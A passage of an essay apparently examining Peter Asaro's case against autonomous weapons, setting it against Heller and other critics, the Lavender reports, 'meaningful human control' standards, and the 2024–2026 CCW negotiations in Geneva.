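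Asaro also relies on the right not to be killed arbitrarily. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice considered some states' argument that using such weapons would violate the right to life. The court held that the right applies during hostilities but that IHL determines which killings are arbitrary, so one cannot determine from the human rights treaty alone whether a death from a particular weapon in war was unlawful.

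Asaro's argument is close to circular when he applies it to war. He needs human rights law to show that a killing without a specific human decision is arbitrary. But under human rights law, IHL determines which killings in war are arbitrary, and it supports his conclusion only if it already requires a human decision about each use of force. If a commander may judge an attack in advance, as the Red Cross accepts, then a machine that stays within the limits of her judgment does not kill arbitrarily just because nobody considered the particular victim.

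Skerker, Purves and Jenkins suggest a way to repair the argument in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They propose that soldiers give up their protection from attack only to other human beings, who can understand the value of a life. A soldier who may kill his enemy therefore cannot transfer that permission to a machine. This would explain why a soldier whom the enemy may shoot without a hearing could still object to being shot by a robot. But this is a moral theory about what soldiers implicitly agree to. Under the treaties on targeting, a combatant's loss of protection does not depend on who or what attacks him.

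The argument is much stronger for policing. A prison might install a gun that automatically shoots anyone who climbs the fence. Human rights law does not allow the authorities to treat "people on the fence" as a class they may kill. Whoever shoots must have a reason specific to that prisoner at that moment, such as an immediate threat to someone's life. A governor who set up the gun on Monday could not have had that reason for a man who climbed the fence on Thursday. Killing suspects also denies them their right to a trial.

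Better technology would weaken part of this case. A gun that could reliably recognise an immediate threat to life would not be shooting people as a class. Asaro would then have to rely on his principle that officials who decide about a person's rights must be human, but here at least the principle concerns someone who has a right to due process. Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, notes that war and law enforcement raise some of the same issues, and argues that governments should not treat these weapons only as a disarmament issue.

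### Heller and his critics

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that no one delegates a decision to an autonomous weapon. Such a weapon does not decide anything, he says, but carries out targeting rules that people gave it. When it kills, the person who chose what kinds of people or objects it would attack made the decision. Heller therefore considers it a mistake to object to these weapons on the ground that only humans may decide to kill.

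He adds that soldiers have long attacked without knowing exactly what they will hit. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range. The Cold War CAPTOR mine listened for Soviet submarines and launched a torpedo at any that came close enough. In "reconnaissance by fire", troops shoot at a suspected enemy position to see whether anyone moves or shoots back.

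Asaro can accept that machines do not decide. His stricter definition requires only that no human made a specific decision to use force, which is true of the torpedo however one describes its software. The examples, like the Harpy, are stronger evidence against his claim about existing law, because Heller reports that armed forces have long used such weapons without ethical objection.

Schwarz and Renic, both members of the robot arms control committee that Asaro co-founded, answered Heller in a 2025 symposium. They say that critics are concerned about a machine taking over a role that used to depend on human judgment, and need not believe that it decides as a person does. They also consider the torpedo and the mine poor comparisons, because the systems that worry critics will use AI to identify targets by a much broader set of criteria. This is a good reason to treat a weapon that searches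 for people in a city differently from one that searches for submarines, but the difference is one of degree, and Asaro's principle applies to both.

Heller's reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, focuses on performance. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it shows that the weapon can comply with IHL there at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks machines may pass this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a dense city. He promises to join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if they can never pass it.

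Heller also argues that IHL mostly has a "machine logic". It sorts people and objects into one of two categories, such as combatant or civilian, usually by what an attacker can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting, and a soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he shows it, for example by raising his hands. Heller admits that some cases require human judgment, including one in which two boys are playing with toy guns, but he thinks critics greatly exaggerate their number.

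This is persuasive for a war between uniformed armies, but much less so for a war against fighters who dress as civilians. Bo points out that AI targeting systems identify such people from assumptions about behaviour, and that regularly changing one's phone number can count towards being classified as a combatant. Journalists and frightened people may change their numbers too. She also doubts that anyone can compare error rates properly, because there are no clear statistics on how often humans make targeting mistakes. Many states also use military AI in teams of people and machines, so it can be difficult to say which made a mistake.

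Heller answers that psychologists have studied how fear, fatigue and bias distort decisions, and that critics cannot assume soldiers do better just because the statistics are incomplete. He adds that if a system's recommendations are accurate, the human who ignores them may be the problem. He thinks humans belong in the loop only when the weapon is untrustworthy.

Bo and Heller also disagree about accountability. Heller notes that a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no war crime, so an accountability gap for machines matters only if it is larger than the one for soldiers. Bo replies that the existing gap is not inevitable, and that armies can use the word "mistake" to hide failures in how they choose targets. She also warns against blaming the wrong person. In some aviation accidents, responsibility stayed with the pilot even though automated systems did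 much of the flying. The same could happen to the soldier Asaro wants in charge of an advisory machine.

Heller's last complaint is that his critics' position, unlike his own, is not falsifiable. This is fair as a response to Schwarz and Renic's prediction that autonomous weapons will make war less humane, since evidence could prove them wrong. It is less fair to a principle like Asaro's. Showing that torture works would not falsify the ban on torture, because the ban does not depend on a prediction that torture fails.

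### Whether dignity adds anything

Some critics prefer to argue from human dignity. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, think that campaigners have relied too much on the rule of distinction. Relying on it implies that a machine may kill soldiers as long as it spares civilians, and engineers might one day build machines that can tell them apart. They would rather base a ban on the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. A 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapon systems*, connects such arguments with Kant's idea that nobody should treat a human being as a mere object.

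The appeal to dignity fills a gap in Asaro's case, because an enemy soldier has no right to a hearing but may still have a claim that someone should recognise him as a person before killing him. This claim often goes unmet in ordinary warfare. An artillery crew may know only a map reference, and Heller argues that soldiers in a firefight rarely have time to reflect on the lives they are taking. If dignity requires attention to each victim, much of what armies lawfully do now violates it. Dignity may therefore be a good reason to change the law, but it is poor evidence of what the law already requires.

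Schwarz and Renic set a lower requirement. They say that even a soldier who fires without knowing who is there understands what a human target is and what it means to kill one, and that a machine does not. But the officer who launches an autonomous weapon can understand this as well as the soldier does. Heller quotes Sparrow, a critic of these weapons, who accepts that this officer might have the relevant relationship with the people she intends to kill, even if she does not know who they are.

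## From human judgment to "meaningful human control"

Asaro requires that the human in the loop have time to deliberate, training and good information, and be accountable. Otherwise, in his example, an army could defeat the purpose of his rule by having an operator approve whatever the computer suggests, even though no weapon would fire without that approval.

Asaro puts much of the blame on whoever designed that operator's job. People usually hold someone less responsible for a decision made in a hurry, under stress or without the facts. An army that has its operators routinely decide this way therefore weakens responsibility in advance, which he considers unethical in itself. Armies can degrade human decisions until they are no better than a machine's, but he thinks that is no reason to lower the standard.

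### Twenty seconds per target

The Israeli system Lavender is a well-known case to compare with these conditions. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that officers spent 20 seconds checking a target's sex. It also reported that they did not have to examine the intelligence that had led the system to mark someone, and that an earlier check of a sample had found the system right about 90% of the time.

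If that account is accurate, the officers approved targets with too little time and information. Suppose the system wrongly marks 100 people, 95 of them men. An officer who checks only whether the target is male will catch five of the mistakes. Training seems to have been less of a problem, since these were intelligence staff. Accountability is harder to judge, because the officer approved the target but his superiors decided how little checking was enough.

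The Israeli military disputed the account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to identify militants, and said analysts must verify each target independently. The disagreement is therefore about what the officers did, and outsiders cannot settle it without the targeting records.

Lavender is not an autonomous weapon system by Asaro's definition, because people approved the targets and carried out the strikes. A treaty that banned only weapons that fire without human approval would not cover it. His conditions would rule out the practice the officers described, so those conditions may matter more than his definition for how armies use AI now.

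### Small steps

Anderson and Waxman have a practical objection to any such treaty. They think automation in weapons is inevitable because automation is spreading through technology generally, fighting is getting faster, and governments are under pressure to protect their soldiers. They also expect it to arrive gradually, so no obvious point separates a weapon under human control from an autonomous one.

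They imagine a small armed robot that scouts ahead of soldiers in a town. At first it looks for enemy weapons and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire. In the next version the robot starts the attack itself and the soldier can only veto it. A later version asks permission only when it expects civilian harm above a certain level. The soldier's role shrinks each time, though each version may look like a modest improvement on the one before.

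Asaro replies that this is a slippery slope argument in reverse. Anderson and Waxman seem to ask people to accept the end result because no single step towards it looked too bad. He thinks an unacceptable result should instead make people look for a principle for deciding where to stop. His principle is that "a human being needs to be meaningfully involved" in each decision about whether to use lethal force.

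This principle does draw a line in the example, allowing the first robot because the soldier decides to fire and ruling out the second because the soldier only has a chance to object. Laws can draw lines across gradual changes and often do, as with speed limits.

The word "meaningfully" is harder to apply. A soldier can think about each alert if the first robot sends him two an hour, but he may approve them all if it sends two a minute. Anderson and Waxman similarly warn that a system may turn out to be effectively autonomous because its operators lack the time or training to do their part. An inspector who took the robot apart would find the same machine at either alert rate. He would need to know how many alerts it sends and what the soldier does with them, and armies rarely share that information.

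Asaro uses the history of technology to dispute the claim that autonomous weapons are inevitable. He argues that inventions look inevitable in hindsight because they happened. The light bulb succeeded only after many failed attempts to sell it, and it spread because other people built electrical utilities and appliances. When he wrote, engineers had been able to build electric cars for a century, yet few people thought a switch to them was inevitable. He concludes that being able to build an autonomous weapon does not commit anyone to using it, and that calling its use inevitable makes a ban look pointless before anyone has debated one.

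Anderson and Waxman nevertheless came closer to predicting what would happen. In 2012 Asaro wrote that the systems he wanted to ban did not exist. By September 2026, as The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), countries were already developing and using weapons that can select targets and use force against them without human involvement. But Asaro had added that governments could still ban such weapons after armies had started using them. Anderson and Waxman themselves give an example, the ban on poison gas, which they say has survived with considerable effectiveness. They regard the ban on landmines as an exception and expect the states most likely to build autonomous weapons to ignore a treaty, but this is a political argument that technological progress does not settle.

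### Swarms, loitering munitions and missile defence

Suppose an officer sees a column of twelve enemy trucks and sends forty small drones to destroy it. The drones decide among themselves which of them will hit each truck. If "each case" means each truck, nobody made the twelve decisions that Asaro requires. But he also says that each use of force requires an informed decision about "those lives", which suggests that one decision can cover several people. On that reading the officer has done enough, because she looked at the column and decided to attack the people in it. Telling the drones to find and destroy any military trucks within 20 kilometres would not have been enough.

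Government experts drew a similar distinction in Geneva in September 2026, when they were deciding which weapons their text covered. According to a United Nations transcript, their chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system chooses among them, the system still counts as autonomous.

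Loitering munitions circle over an area until they find a target. One that sends back video and waits for an operator's order passes Asaro's test, provided the operator can see enough and has time to think. The Harpy fails because it attacks enemy radars by itself. Some weapons could work either way. An army might program one to continue without its operator if the enemy jams the link, and it would then fail the test mid-flight. The experts in Geneva avoided this difficulty by classifying weapons by their capabilities, whereas Asaro looks at how the decision to use force is made.

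Missile defence leaves the least time for judgment. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile, and that the battery's crew, trained to trust the system, had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It is doubtful whether this human involvement was meaningful.

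Asaro allows that a treaty might exempt anti-missile systems. The best justification is that nobody is inside an incoming missile, so a decision to destroy it isn't usually a decision to take a life. The exemption would not cover a system that also fires at aircraft.

The Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a test that is easier to apply. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by people or use a target profile that represents people, and to limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars, tanks and warships. A bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target, but unlike a tank, it may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes. Missile defences, the Harpy and an aircraft that hunts tanks could all pass this test without a human decision about each target. But tanks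 have crews, and Asaro would require a human decision about their lives as well.

### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British organisation named after the rule on reviewing new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. That April it asked the British government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. Asaro's article does not use the phrase.

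Asaro had read Article 36 before it introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". His article twice cites a March 2012 statement in which the organisation's Matthew Bolton, Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes called for a ban on autonomous armed robots. His own phrase "meaningfully involved" may have suggested Article 36's wording, but the resemblance is weak evidence because other people were using the word too. For example, Anderson and Waxman, who opposed a ban, warned in April 2013 that an operator might be unable to "meaningfully remain" on the loop.

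Asaro's argument and the idea of meaningful human control overlap more in substance than in wording. In 2016 Heather Roff and Moyes wrote that meaningful human control would require predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment with a chance to intervene, and accountability. Asaro had asked for time, information and accountability four years earlier, but his conditions for the person who decides did not include predictable technology. Predictability matters much more if that person makes the decision hours before the weapon fires, because she then has to foresee what it will do.

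"Control" is also a looser word than "judgment". A commander can control a weapon by limiting where it flies and for how long, without judging any particular target. This made "meaningful human control" acceptable to people who would have rejected Asaro's demand for a human decision every time, but they could still disagree about what the phrase meant.

### Three standards

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 uses different wording again, requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 revision kept that phrase. American officials have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without manually controlling it. As Anderson and Waxman note, the 2012 version also required training that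 covered whether an autonomous system suits particular battlefield conditions.

The three standards give different answers for the tank-hunting aircraft that a commander launches for six hours:

| Standard | What a human must do | Tank-hunting aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Asaro's principle | Make an informed decision about the lives at stake in each use of force | Forbidden, unless someone decides on each strike |
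| Control over an attack as a whole | Judge in advance every strike the weapon may carry out, and limit its area and time accordingly | Allowed if the commander can foresee the strikes well enough |
| The Pentagon's directive | Exercise whatever level of judgment is appropriate to the weapon and the situation | Allowed if the decision to launch involves enough judgment |

A requirement of human control over an attack as a whole is only as strict as the definition of "attack", which lawyers dispute. But it does let a military lawyer ask the commander what the aircraft is likely to meet during the six hours. If she cannot answer for the fifth hour, she has to shorten the mission. The directive's term "appropriate" is harder for the lawyer to apply because the directive does not set a minimum. Asaro's standard is the clearest about who must decide and when, but he can apply it to existing weapons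 only by making exceptions.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts drafted "a set of elements of an instrument", and on 4 September 2026 they adopted a final report.

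Anderson and Waxman predicted in 2013 that states would be unable to agree on what counts as a prohibited autonomous weapon. The experts have since agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Their draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes them as combinations of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still qualifies if a human set the parameters of its targets. But the prediction was about prohibited weapons, and it is much easier to agree on which weapons to discuss than on which to ban.

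The wording on human involvement changed during the talks. In March 2026 the draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. When discussing the final text in September, the American and Turkish delegates both used the phrase "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to "control".

The text also gives human judgment a narrower purpose than Asaro does. In an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the experts' chair describes control and human judgment as required to ensure compliance with the law. Asaro argues that a human must decide even if a machine would comply better. If human judgment is only a means of compliance, a state could argue that less of it is needed as machines improve.

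At that meeting Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. In August the ICRC had urged states to keep the detailed measures on that point. The chair, however, told the meeting that the text specifies how humans exercise control and judgment.

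States also disagree about whether the requirement is already law:

- **Turkey** stated for the record that the phrase sets no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct human control, according to the United Nations transcript of the experts' session. It opposes using the text as a basis for a binding treaty.
- **Russia** regards human control as an important way of ensuring compliance with IHL, but wants each state to choose its own methods. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions.
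- **The United States** praised the new paragraphs for explaining why complying with IHL makes control and human judgment necessary. It wants more work on how existing rules apply, and Reuters listed it with Russia among the states that oppose new binding rules.
- **India** asked for more time to deliberate and for a forum where states can compare how they apply the agreed elements at home, which treats them more as guidance for national policy.
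- **Austria, Switzerland, South Africa and Panama** wanted negotiations on new rules. Switzerland aimed for a binding instrument but would accept one that combined legal and political commitments.

Asaro agrees with Russia and Turkey that existing law already contains whatever requirement there is, but he thinks the requirement is strict and wants a treaty to spell it out. The governments that rely most on existing law think it demands much less than he does. The governments closest to him politically mostly ask for new rules, perhaps because they doubt they could persuade the others that existing law already forbids these weapons.

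The Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, had to decide what to do with the experts' text. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) described a plan by Peru's ambassador for fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, ending with a draft protocol. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted its supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

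That majority could not overcome the consensus rule. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which is sympathetic to a treaty, reports that delegates argued over whether the instrument should mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Asaro uses the same two verbs for his own treaty. A state that agrees to clarify or codify the law commits itself only to what it already believes the law requires. For Asaro that means a ban, but for Turkey it adds no new obligations.

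At about two in the morning on the last night, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and the conference told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts have two years to do this, and the mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

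The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. South Africa, which also wants negotiations, had warned in September that splitting the talks across several forums could deepen divisions. India prefers the CCW because it includes the major military powers. A treaty without those powers could be much stricter, but it would not bind some of the states most likely to build the weapons. It might still discourage their use, as Asaro thinks the landmine ban did.
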